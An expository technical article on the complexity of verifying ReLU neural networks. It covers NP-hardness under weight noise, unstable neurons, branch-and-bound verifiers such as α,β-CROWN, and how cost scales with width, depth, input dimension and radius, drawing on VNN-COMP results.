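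Fractional inputs cannot do better. At a = b = c = 1/2, for example, the clause contributes −1/6. In general, moving an input a distance δ away from 0 or 1 costs δ/3 for every occurrence of its variable. It can gain at most δ/3 for each occurrence in a clause that the rounded assignment violates, and nothing in the other clauses, which already contribute their maximum. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 thus never lowers the output, and the maximum over all inputs is exactly

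(m − u)/3,

where u is the least number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

If u could be as small as 1, an unsatisfiable formula's network might have a maximum output only 1/3 below that of a satisfiable one. Soltanalian avoids this small gap by using a theorem of Håstad's that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 19m/60, which is halfway between the two and leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The network is therefore unsafe in the first case and safe in the second.

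Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^(−11), about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. (The model also rounds the results to a fine grid and clips them to lie between −2 and 2, and the network has one extra, inactive ReLU to ensure that the grid is fine enough.) Changing one weight or bias moves the output by at most twice the change, and the multipliers for all of them add up to at most 23m. The average size of the noise is 0.8 × 2^(−11), so the output moves on average by at most

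23m × 0.8/2048 ≈ 0.009m,

compared with a margin of m/60 ≈ 0.017m. The noise terms are independent, so their total is rarely far above its average. For m of at least 64, which one can always reach by copying the formula, the verification answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). For 64 clauses this is above 99.96%.

Suppose a sound and complete verifier took expected polynomial time on the noisy copies of every network. One could then decide whether a formula is satisfiable by building its network, adding noise and running the verifier for up to 100 times its expected time. The verifier would time out with probability at most 1/100, the noise would change the answer with probability below 1/1,000, and a small error in generating the noise on a real computer would add at most 1/100 to the probability of failure. This would put NP inside BPP, the class of problems that randomised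 algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Most complexity theorists consider that almost as unlikely as P = NP. The same conclusion would follow from a polynomial-time verifier that leaves at most a tenth of the noisy copies of every network undecided.

### Why the margin has to grow

The noise affects more weights as the network grows, so its possible effect on the output grows in proportion to m. Unlike a constant margin, a margin of m/60 grows at the same rate. Soltanalian illustrated this with networks made of up to 128 identical blocks. In one family, every block contained an unsatisfied clause, so the margin grew with the number of blocks. In the other, only one block did. He measured the noise level at which the bound on the change in output still guaranteed the answer in half of the trials. From one block to 128, this level hardly changed for the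 first family, going from 0.00115 to 0.00113, but fell from 0.00115 to 0.0000085 for the second.

These figures show when the bound guarantees the answer, but the answer often stays the same under more noise. Soltanalian computed the true maximum of noisy networks with a growing margin. At a noise level of 0.042, the answer stayed the same in 70% of cases with one block and 99% with 128 blocks. But at 0.063, the noise shifted the maximum systematically, and adding blocks no longer brought the rate close to 100%.

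A constant margin would still rule out smoothed polynomial time in Spielman and Teng's sense. Their definition allows the running time to grow polynomially in 1/σ, so one could shrink the noise in proportion to 1/m and use the same argument as for the travelling salesman problem. The growing margin also gives hardness at a fixed noise level, however large the network.

The result probably does not depend on the details of the four-ReLU construction. Soltanalian sketches a second argument based on max-cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. A network that sums |xi − xj| over all edges, using two ReLUs for each, has the largest possible number of such edges as its maximum output. Approximating that number closely is also NP-hard, which again gives a margin that grows with the size of the problem.

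### What the theorem covers

In the theorem's setting, an adversary designs a network and noise then slightly perturbs its weights and biases. The region of allowed inputs and the output threshold stay fixed. The noise has an absolute size that is small compared with the original weights, most of which are between 1/3 and 1. Stronger noise might make the networks easier to verify, but it would also change what they compute.

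The theorem does not establish how long verifiers take on typical trained networks. Soltanalian notes that polynomial algorithms may still exist for networks with few inputs or few unstable neurons, and for networks to which training has given helpful margins. If trained networks turn out to be easier to verify than networks that encode formulas, the mere presence of small random errors in their weights cannot be the reason, because the theorem's noisy encodings have such errors too.

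## Unstable neurons as the source of difficulty in network verification

A ReLU network is hard to verify mainly because of its unstable neurons, the ReLUs that can be either active or inactive within the region being verified. Every other ReLU either outputs 0 throughout the region or passes its input on unchanged, so a verifier can treat it as linear.

### Two neurons, three cases

Take inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and the network

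y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2).

The property to verify is that y never exceeds 2.5. It holds because the largest value of y is 2, which occurs whenever x1 = 1.

Bound propagation starts with the input range of each neuron. Both ranges run from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. Ranges alone show only that each term is at most 2 and y at most 4. A better method puts a straight line above each ReLU. If the input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

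max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which here is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. This is still too weak to prove the property, and it doesn't provide a counterexample either.

Branch and bound now splits the problem:

1. If the first neuron is inactive, its term is 0 and the other is at most 2, so y ≤ 2.
2. If both neurons are active, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
3. If the first is active and the second inactive, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

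These cases cover every input, so they prove the property. Unlike Case 1, the case where the first neuron is active requires a split on the second neuron, because the bound (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 still reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1.

Stable neurons make a network larger without adding cases to check. For example, if the output gains a third term, max(0, x1 + 3), the new neuron's input lies between 2 and 4, so the neuron is stable and the term equals x1 + 3. The true maximum rises to 6 and the unsplit bound to 7, but checking the same three cases still proves that the output never exceeds 6.5.

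A verifier can also split the input region. In the original example, cutting the range of x2 into four equal parts gives four boxes, and the line bounds are at most 2.4 on each. This approach suits networks with few inputs.

### Why search trees stay below 2^U cases

Each split fixes one unstable neuron, so with U unstable neurons, no branch of the search needs more than U splits. The tree therefore has at most 2^U final cases, each a linear program. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) compare a network of 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, with a network of 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. They expect the larger network to be much easier to verify, and its worst case is 2^100 cases, compared with 2^200 for the smaller one.

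A problem with 100 unstable neurons can have up to 2^100 cases, far too many for any computer to check, so verification is practical only if most branches end early. If the bounds settled every branch after 10 splits, the verifier would need to check only 1,024 cases. *Reluplex* (2017), which describes one of the first verifiers for ReLU networks, reported that many ReLUs never needed a split.

One split can also stabilise other neurons. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives an example in which x1 lies between −1 and 1, x2 lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons have inputs 2·x1 and x1 − x2. If the first neuron is inactive, x1 is at most 0, so x1 − x2 is at most 0 and the second neuron is inactive too. Splitting on the second neuron first works less well, because its inactive case implies only that x1 ≤ x2, which leaves the first neuron unstable.

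The order of splits therefore matters, as the order of decisions does in SAT. Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose the next split on the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The program reduced average verification time by 6% to 56% compared with the fixed rules built into the verifier Marabou.

Many combinations of neuron states are also impossible. In a single layer with two inputs, each neuron switches state along a line. A hundred lines divide the input square into at most 5,051 pieces, so at most 5,051 of the 2^100 combinations can occur. The number of possible pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs, and a network that takes images has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

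### The α,β-CROWN verifier

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, combines these ideas. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include its developers' description of the method.

The α refers to optimised linear bounds. A ReLU with a negative weight needs a line below it, and α·z works for any α between 0 and 1. Suppose the first example subtracted its second term instead of adding it. The upper bound would be

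(x1 + x2 + 2)/2 − α(x1 − x2).

Its maximum is 3 when α = 1 but 2 when α = 1/2, and that network's true maximum is 2. α,β-CROWN adjusts the values of α for all neurons together by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step improvement also used to train networks.

The β refers to split constraints. In Swisa and Katz's example, the case "first neuron inactive" means that 2·x1 ≤ 0. A bound that ignores this constraint puts x1 − x2 at up to 1. For any β ≥ 0, however, −β · 2·x1 is at least 0 in this case, so adding it gives a valid upper bound:

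x1 − x2 ≤ x1 − x2 − β · 2·x1.

With β = 1/2, the right side is −x2, which is at most 0. The verifier can also search for good multipliers by gradient steps, without calling a linear programming solver for every case.

Cutting planes carry information from one branch to others, as learned clauses do. If p3 and p7 are 1 when neurons 3 and 7 are active and 0 otherwise, the clause (not active3 or not active7) becomes the inequality p3 + p7 ≤ 1, which also tightens bounds in branches where neither neuron has been split. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* describes how α,β-CROWN extracts such cuts from branches it has already settled. The verifier strengthens the cuts by scoring each neuron's influence on the result, and it can generate hundreds of useful cuts in a run.

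Most of this work consists of matrix operations, so a graphics processor can bound many cases in parallel. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem and tight neuron ranges to a mixed-integer programming solver.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Before verifiers combined all these methods, many researchers tried to prove robustness with better bounds alone. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed a limit shared by a large family of bounding methods, which replace each ReLU separately with a convex region that contains its graph. The smallest such region is the triangle between the upper line and max(0, z), so no method in the family can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses this triangle for every neuron.

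In the first example, that limit is 3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both neurons have input 1 and output 1, but each triangle allows an output of 1.5. A better bounding algorithm cannot close the gap between 3 and 2, because 3 is the exact optimum of the relaxed problem.

Salman and colleagues measured the gap on image classifiers by looking for the largest perturbation radius, meaning the greatest allowed change to each pixel, at which a classifier provably keeps its answer. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problems exactly, but the radii they proved were only slightly larger than those from a method that needs much less computation. Attacks that searched for misclassified images succeeded only at radii 1.5 to 5 times larger than the proven ones. Weak attacks could explain some of this difference, but the relaxation also fell well short of exact verification results where the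 researchers had them.

The barrier applies only to methods that relax neurons one at a time without splitting. Relaxing the two neurons in the example together removes the gap. The output y is a convex function, with value 2 at both corners where x1 = 1 and value 0 at both corners where x1 = −1. It therefore never exceeds x1 + 1, the plane through these corner values, which proves y ≤ 2 without a split. Joint relaxations of many neurons can need very many inequalities, so verifiers mostly use splits and selected cuts instead.

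Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-and-Verify* that α,β-CROWN without cuts verified 71% of test images on one small digit classifier. Adding inferred cuts raised this to 76%, almost reaching the upper bound of 76.5% on the share that could be verified. On a larger classifier of colour images, inferred cuts raised the share from 47% to 51%, with an upper bound of 65%.

### Does instability cause the cost?

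If unstable neurons cause the cost, a network trained to have fewer of them should be faster to verify. Xiao and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the training objective for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + u·l),

where l and u are the bounds on the neuron's input. For l = −2 and u = 2, the penalty is about 1. For the stable neuron with l = 2 and u = 4, it is about −1. Training therefore pushes neurons towards stability.

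For a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, an exact verifier with a limit of one hour per image proved robustness for only 19 of 100 images and took 2,970 seconds on average. Training the classifier so that most weights were zero or nearly zero, then removing the small ones, raised the proven share to 89% and cut the average time to 12 seconds. Removing some ReLUs as well cut the time to 6.4 seconds. Adding the stability penalty cut it to 0.49 seconds, with robustness proven for 94% of images. Across the digit classifiers tested, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster.

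This experiment does not isolate the effect of instability. The penalty changes the weights and therefore the function the network computes. Also, the largest improvement came from sparse weights, before the researchers added the penalty.

Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, ran a cleaner test. Their tool, ReluSplitter, makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function. It relies on the identity

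t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t).

The stable neuron max(0, x1 + 3) from the example can thus become

max(0, max(0, x1) − max(0, −x1) + 3).

The outputs are identical, but the two new inner neurons are unstable. They only double the number of activation patterns that can occur, because they are never active together. Li and Nguyen count two extra unstable neurons as four times as many cases, which overstates the increase.

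The replacement also makes the network larger, so Li and Nguyen built control networks with the same added structure but no added instability. They used only problems the verifier had originally solved within a minute or two, and gave it three times as long on the modified versions. The table shows the extra time as a multiple of the original, so 1 means verification took twice as long.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Destabilised, mean | Destabilised, median | Destabilised, maximum |
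|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 55.59 |
| Digits | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 |
| Digits | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 |
| Digits | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 |
| Colour images (Oval21) | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 |
| Colour images (Oval21) | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 |

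Instability alone can therefore turn an easy problem into a very slow one. Of 55 destabilised image problems that had timed out, only 7 became solvable with a 20-minute limit. But the medians are low, so the run times of many problems hardly changed. Li and Nguyen explain that start-up time makes up most of the run time of very easy problems. α,β-CROWN was almost unaffected on ACAS Xu, probably because these networks have only five inputs and the verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons.

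Verifiers can also reduce instability during the search, without changing the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriStable, which checks after each split whether other neurons have become stable. This check, parallel search and restarts together let VeriStable solve 12 times as many problems as its predecessor, NeuralSAT.

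Most verifiers compute the ranges of hidden neurons once and do not update them after each split, because updating is slow. Zhou and colleagues describe a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per case. Clip-and-Verify speeds up the updates by using the constraints from splits and from earlier bounds to shrink the input region. In Swisa and Katz's example, the constraint 2·x1 ≤ 0 cuts the range of x1 to between −1 and 0. Inserting the smaller range into the stored linear bounds then shows that the second neuron is inactive. On Zhou and colleagues' network, this method takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

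A more thorough version, complete clipping, finds the best multiplier β for each selected neuron and constraint. The best β is either 0 or a value at which one input's coefficient becomes zero, such as 1/2 in the example, so the program only needs to sort these values. On three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region, complete clipping had these effects:

| Benchmark | Cases before | Cases after | Seconds before | Seconds after |
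|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 281 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping cut the number of cases on lsnc by 96% but the time by only 27%, and on nn4sys the extra work per case outweighed the savings. It helped more on a hard drone-control problem. α,β-CROWN had not finished that problem after three days, but with complete clipping it did so in 22 hours, after more than a billion cases. Zhou and colleagues do not separate the effect of stabilising neurons from that of tightening the bounds on neurons that stay unstable.

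### When the count misleads

U is a poor predictor of run time when most unstable neurons barely affect the output. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the error is

−l·u/(u − l).

This is 1 for l = −2 and u = 2, but only about 0.01 for l = −0.01 and u = 2. The neuron's output weight then scales the error. Suppose the first example had another 100 unstable neurons, each with inputs between −2 and 2 and an output weight of 0.001. Together they would add at most 0.2 to y, so the original three cases would still prove y ≤ 2.5, even though U would be 102 and 2^U would be about 5 × 10^30.

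A neuron's position also matters, because an unstable neuron in an early layer passes its error on to later layers, where wider ranges can make other neurons count as unstable. The number of unstable neurons therefore depends partly on how tight the bounds are. In the third layer of Xiao and colleagues' digit classifiers, simple interval arithmetic overestimated this number by 128.5%, while a more careful version kept the overestimate below 37%.

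The property's margin, the distance between the worst output and the limit, can change how much work verification takes even if the network and input region stay the same. In the original two-neuron example, U is 2 for all three of the following properties. The bound of 3 proves y ≤ 3.1 with no splits, while proving y ≤ 2.5 takes three cases. The property y ≤ 1.9 is false, and a short search would find the counterexample x1 = x2 = 1.

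False properties are often quick to disprove because once an attack finds a counterexample, the verifier needs no search tree, however many neurons are unstable. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most reduces the margin and returns it to the allowed region if it leaves.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tested the fraction of unstable neurons alongside other possible causes of difficulty. They built 225 problems that they could prove robust by construction, added two existing benchmarks, and ran five verifiers. One of their measures is effective dimension, which describes how many inputs the margin is sensitive to. If g is the list of the margin's rates of change with respect to each input, the effective dimension is the average over sampled points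 of

(sum of |gi|)² / (sum of gi²).

The effective dimension is 1 if only one input matters and r if r inputs matter equally. When it was small, the fraction of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out. Seven problems about colour images had effective dimensions above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove any one of them.

Loose bounds were another cause of difficulty. On 16 of the digit problems, the gap between simple interval bounds and the sampled margin was at least 200,000 times the margin itself, several orders of magnitude more than on the rest. Very small margins also led to wrong answers. When the perturbation radius was 99.9% of the exact radius at which a classifier's answer could change, several verifiers reported nonexistent counterexamples, mainly because of numerical tolerances.

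The difficulty unstable neurons cause also depends on the verifier. In one family of problems, Troxell and colleagues used pairs of neurons such as max(0, x + 0.1) and max(0, 0.1 − x). Both are unstable for x between −1 and 1, but the larger of the two outputs is always at least 0.1. A verifier that relaxes the neurons separately loses this connection and has to recover it by splitting or by tightening its bounds. With a limit of 10 minutes per problem, PyRAT solved all 14 problems in this family, averaging 21 seconds each, while α,β-CROWN solved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

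## How verification cost grows with network size and perturbation radius

Each unstable neuron can double a verifier's search, so wider layers, more layers, more varying inputs or a larger perturbation radius should all increase the computation needed by adding such neurons. For each of these factors, theorems show that verification can be hard even in very restricted cases. The best measurements come from the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where the number of varying inputs matters much more than the size of the network.

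### The 2026 competition

In the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark supplies the networks, the properties and a time limit for each instance. The limits normally total at most six hours per benchmark. Each team picks one of three rented machines of equal cost, and most choose one with a single graphics processor. Teams earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 track had 24, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances.

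Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months, using the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to write most of the code.

These totals warrant some caution. The teams themselves vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Many instances are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, decided 1,551 instances, although it also gave 14 wrong answers.

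The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claim that a property holds. A tool loses points for a false claim only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, which samples inputs and proves nothing, reported 204 times that a property held and received two penalties in total. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

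The table shows how little the number of parameters reveals about difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller (lsnc) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
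| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 neurons each, were among the first to be verified. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN now settles many of the same instances in about two seconds. It also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But it left more than a third of the transformer instances undecided, and those networks are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16.

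### Width

A single hidden layer can already make verification hard if it is wide enough. Froese and colleagues start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. The problem is to divide the vertices into two groups so that the edges running between the groups have a positive total weight. Deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete. Their network has one input per vertex and two ReLUs per edge, and computes

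y = sum over all edges ij of w_ij · |xi − xj|.

If the inputs are 1 for one group of vertices and 0 for the other, y is the total weight between the groups. Fractional inputs can produce a positive output only if some division into two groups does. Each threshold t divides the vertices into those with inputs above t and the rest. The thresholds that separate i from j form a range of length |xi − xj|, so y is the integral over t of the weight between the two groups. If y is positive, that weight must be positive for at least one t.

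The effect of width on trained networks has to be measured, because the theorem does not imply that every wide network is hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six convolutional image classifiers of the same basic design, in a standard and a wider version. He used a certified training method, which adjusts the weights so that robustness becomes easier to prove. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 local robustness properties per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

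| Images and radius | Width | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

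Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and raised them by 70% for TinyImageNet. At radius 8/255, widening made no difference to timeouts. The narrow and wide networks were trained separately, so their weights also differ, and even these pairs do not isolate the effect of width perfectly.

At 2/255, too many images time out to tell which network is more robust. The wider one has the lower certified accuracy, but some of the images that timed out may be robust. If all of them were, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Finding out would take a lot of machine time, since the wider network's 1,433 timeouts alone have already used more than 16 days.

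### Depth

A network with one neuron per layer is easy to verify, however deep it is. Each layer computes max(0, a·z + b) from a single number z, so its output either never falls or never rises as z grows. A chain of such layers behaves the same way, so the largest and smallest outputs occur at the two ends of the first neuron's input range. The verifier only has to evaluate the network at those two ends.

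This breaks down with slightly wider layers. *Iterated Narrow Networks*, the 2026 preprint on networks four neurons wide, proves that verification is hard for them even with a single input. A simple example shows how depth can make one input so powerful. The function

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T twice gives two such peaks, and each further application doubles the number. Thirty applications need 60 ReLUs and produce a zigzag with 2^30 straight pieces, about a billion. If all 60 ReLUs were in one hidden layer, a function of one input could have at most 61 pieces. The first 30 binary digits of x determine which piece of the zigzag it falls on, so a single number can carry as much information as 30 Boolean variables.

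Errors in the bounds also accumulate with depth. If a verifier tracks only the range of each neuron in this zigzag network, starting with x between 0 and 1, it computes a range of −2 to 2 for T(x) after one application. The upper bound doubles with every application and reaches 1,024 after ten, although the true output never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation gives the exact range of 0 to 1 every time. Better bounds can thus remove much of the difficulty that depth adds, at least in simple cases like this one.

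The competition has no benchmark that varies depth alone. Its two vision transformers have two and three layers, but they also differ in patch size and training. Another benchmark, which covers small camera movements, has networks with four and six layers, but α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 instances, so depth could make almost no difference to the number decided.

### Input dimension

Having few inputs limits how many activation patterns can occur, even in a wide layer. In a network with one hidden layer, one output and no biases, the planes along which the ReLUs switch state all pass through the origin and cut the input space into cones on which the network is linear. Evaluating the network along the edges of these cones is enough to determine whether the output is positive anywhere. Froese and colleagues point out that a network with m ReLUs and d inputs has at most about 2·m^(d−1) such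 edges. For 300 ReLUs, the bound is 600 edges with two inputs and about 1.6 × 10^10 with five.

For any fixed number of inputs, d, this is a polynomial, but the exponent grows with d. Froese and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could keep the exponent fixed, so that d affected only a separate multiplying factor. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proved that no algorithm can, under a standard conjecture of parameterised complexity. It also proved that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, listing the possibilities is close to the best any algorithm can do in the worst case.

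The competition results fit this pattern well. The seven regular-track benchmarks with at most 30 inputs contain 1,471 instances, and α,β-CROWN decided all but one, even though some of the networks have more than 60 million parameters. Of the 209 instances it failed to decide correctly, 206 come from image classifiers and object detectors with at least 784 inputs. The comparison is not controlled, because the proposers of several image benchmarks had removed the instances that simple methods could settle.

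The two-level lattice networks come closer to a controlled test of size, because they all have two inputs and the same input region, while their parameter counts range from 17,000 to 67 million. The results appear to be listed from the smallest network to the largest, since every tool's times rise along the list. α,β-CROWN's first few proofs took about 1 second each, and its last few took between 7 and 8 seconds. A network nearly 4,000 times as large thus took about seven times as long to verify. Other verifiers scaled worse; NNV took 37 seconds on the first network and over 500 on some medium-sized ones, and it proved nothing about the largest.

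These networks are unusually favourable for verification. Each computes a combination of maxima and minima of at most 64 linear functions, and most of its weights are zero, so the function is much simpler than one would expect from the parameter count. The input region is also two-dimensional, so a verifier can split it efficiently.

### Why a huge image classifier can be easy

VGG-16 takes images with 150,528 input values, but some of the competition's properties let only one of them change. To see why this matters, take a neuron in the first layer whose input is z for the original image. If every varying input can change by up to ε, the neuron's input stays within

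z ± ε · (|w1| + ... + |wk|),

where w1 to wk are the weights of the k inputs that vary. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255. If 3,072 inputs vary, the neuron's input can move by about 0.12 in either direction, which might easily take it across zero. If ten vary, it can move by only 0.0004, so the neuron is almost certainly stable.

In a convolutional network, most neurons in the early layers do not depend on a given pixel. Each first-layer neuron of VGG-16 takes input from a 3-by-3 window of pixels. A single pixel lies in nine such windows, and the network applies 64 filters to each window, so changing the pixel affects at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others keep fixed values. The change spreads through later layers, but those have far fewer neurons.

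The parameter count also overstates the difficulty. About three quarters of VGG-16's 138 million parameters are weights leading into a single layer of 4,096 neurons. These weights add multiplications, which a graphics processor does quickly, but a verifier splits on neurons, not weights.

α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the VGG-16 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, close to the average limit of 1,200. PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved 15 instances each and failed on these three. The slow instances probably let many more pixels vary, although Ladner and colleagues do not list the number for each instance. The 18 proofs are therefore weak evidence that anyone could verify VGG-16 against changes to every pixel at the radii that researchers use for smaller classifiers.

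### Perturbation radius

In the worst case, verification remains hard however small the radius is. Froese and colleagues' hardness proof works for any region of allowed inputs that contains some small ball. The proof uses networks without biases. Halving all the inputs of such a network halves its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding suitable biases moves the origin to the centre of the chosen region.

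This construction relies on every ReLU switching state exactly at the centre of the region, so shrinking the radius never stabilises any of them. In a trained network, almost every neuron has a nonzero input at the centre. By the formula above, a first-layer neuron becomes stable once ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights is less than |z|, and neurons in deeper layers also stabilise as ε shrinks. Below some radius, the whole network is linear around the image, and verification requires only a single bound.

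Larger radii make verification harder only up to a point, because the property eventually becomes false and a counterexample is easy to find. The two-neuron network used earlier to explain branch and bound shows the whole range. It computes

y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2).

Let both inputs vary by up to r around x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and let the property be y ≤ 4.2. The true maximum of y is 2 + 2r.

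- Up to r = 0.5, both neurons are stable and the network is linear.
- From 0.5 to 0.9, both are unstable, but the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 1.5 + 3r, which is still enough for a proof.
- From 0.9 to 1.1, the property is true but the relaxation cannot prove it, so the verifier has to split.
- Above 1.1, the property is false, and x1 = 1 + r with x2 = 0 is a counterexample.

Cost peaks near the radius at which the property becomes false, much as the difficulty of random 3-SAT peaks near the satisfiability threshold.

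One competition benchmark varies the radius while keeping the network and image fixed. It uses three traffic sign classifiers, three images for each, and radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale. Within each group of five, the results again seem to follow the order of the radii. At the smallest radius, α,β-CROWN found one counterexample in 316 seconds and left the other eight instances undecided after 480 seconds. At radius 3, it found seven counterexamples within 6 seconds and an eighth in 246 seconds, and left one instance undecided. At the three largest radii, it found a counterexample for each of the 27 instances within 4 seconds.

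Here a larger radius made the instances much easier. But the experiment covers only one side of the peak, because no tool proved any of the 45 properties. The classifiers are also binarised, meaning most of their weights and neuron outputs can only be 1 or −1, so the times may not carry over to ReLU networks.

Kaulen's classifiers had fewer timeouts at 8/255 than at 2/255, probably partly because the verifier found more counterexamples at the larger radius. It found them for about 13% of the correctly classified images with the standard-width network trained for 2/255, and about 36% with the one trained for 8/255. The different training is another likely reason, since a network that must resist larger changes has to respond less sharply to its inputs. This also makes its standard accuracy much lower. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of the radius from the effect of training.

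A small network can be hard to verify if the input region is large. The network in the drone controller benchmark, lsnc, has 275 parameters, but the property covers a wide range of the drone's possible states rather than the neighbourhood of one state. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its instances. By contrast, the camera movements in the benchmark mentioned above are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Most tools that reported results on it solved at least 90 of its 100 instances, although some of the networks have more than 7 million parameters.

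### Transformers and language models

The competition's vision transformers are tiny versions of the architecture behind today's language models. They have two or three layers and classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60% accuracy. Each verifier has 100 seconds per instance to prove that the answer stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

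The tool ACT claimed to solve all 200 instances, often in about 1 second each. There are reasons to doubt this result. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and decided only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. For many of the transformer instances, no other tool reached an answer to compare with ACT's. The benchmark also excluded instances for which an attack had found a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "robust" would probably not be penalized.

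Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size because of their attention layers. These layers compute a score for every pair of input pieces, such as image patches or words, by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose two of these numbers, a and b, both lie between −1 and 1. From the ranges alone, a verifier can conclude only that a·b lies between −1 and 1. If a and b are always equal, the product is never negative, but the verifier cannot establish this unless it tracks how they are related. The scores then pass through exponentials and a division, which add further errors. Splitting neurons into active and inactive cases does not help with these operations, so α,β-CROWN also splits the ranges of other non-linear functions.

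The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pieces. The competition's transformers divide an image into 4 or 16 patches, so they have at most a few hundred pairs per attention head. A language model that reads 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has up to 16 million pairs per head. The largest language models also have at least hundreds of billions of parameters, over a million times as many as these transformers.

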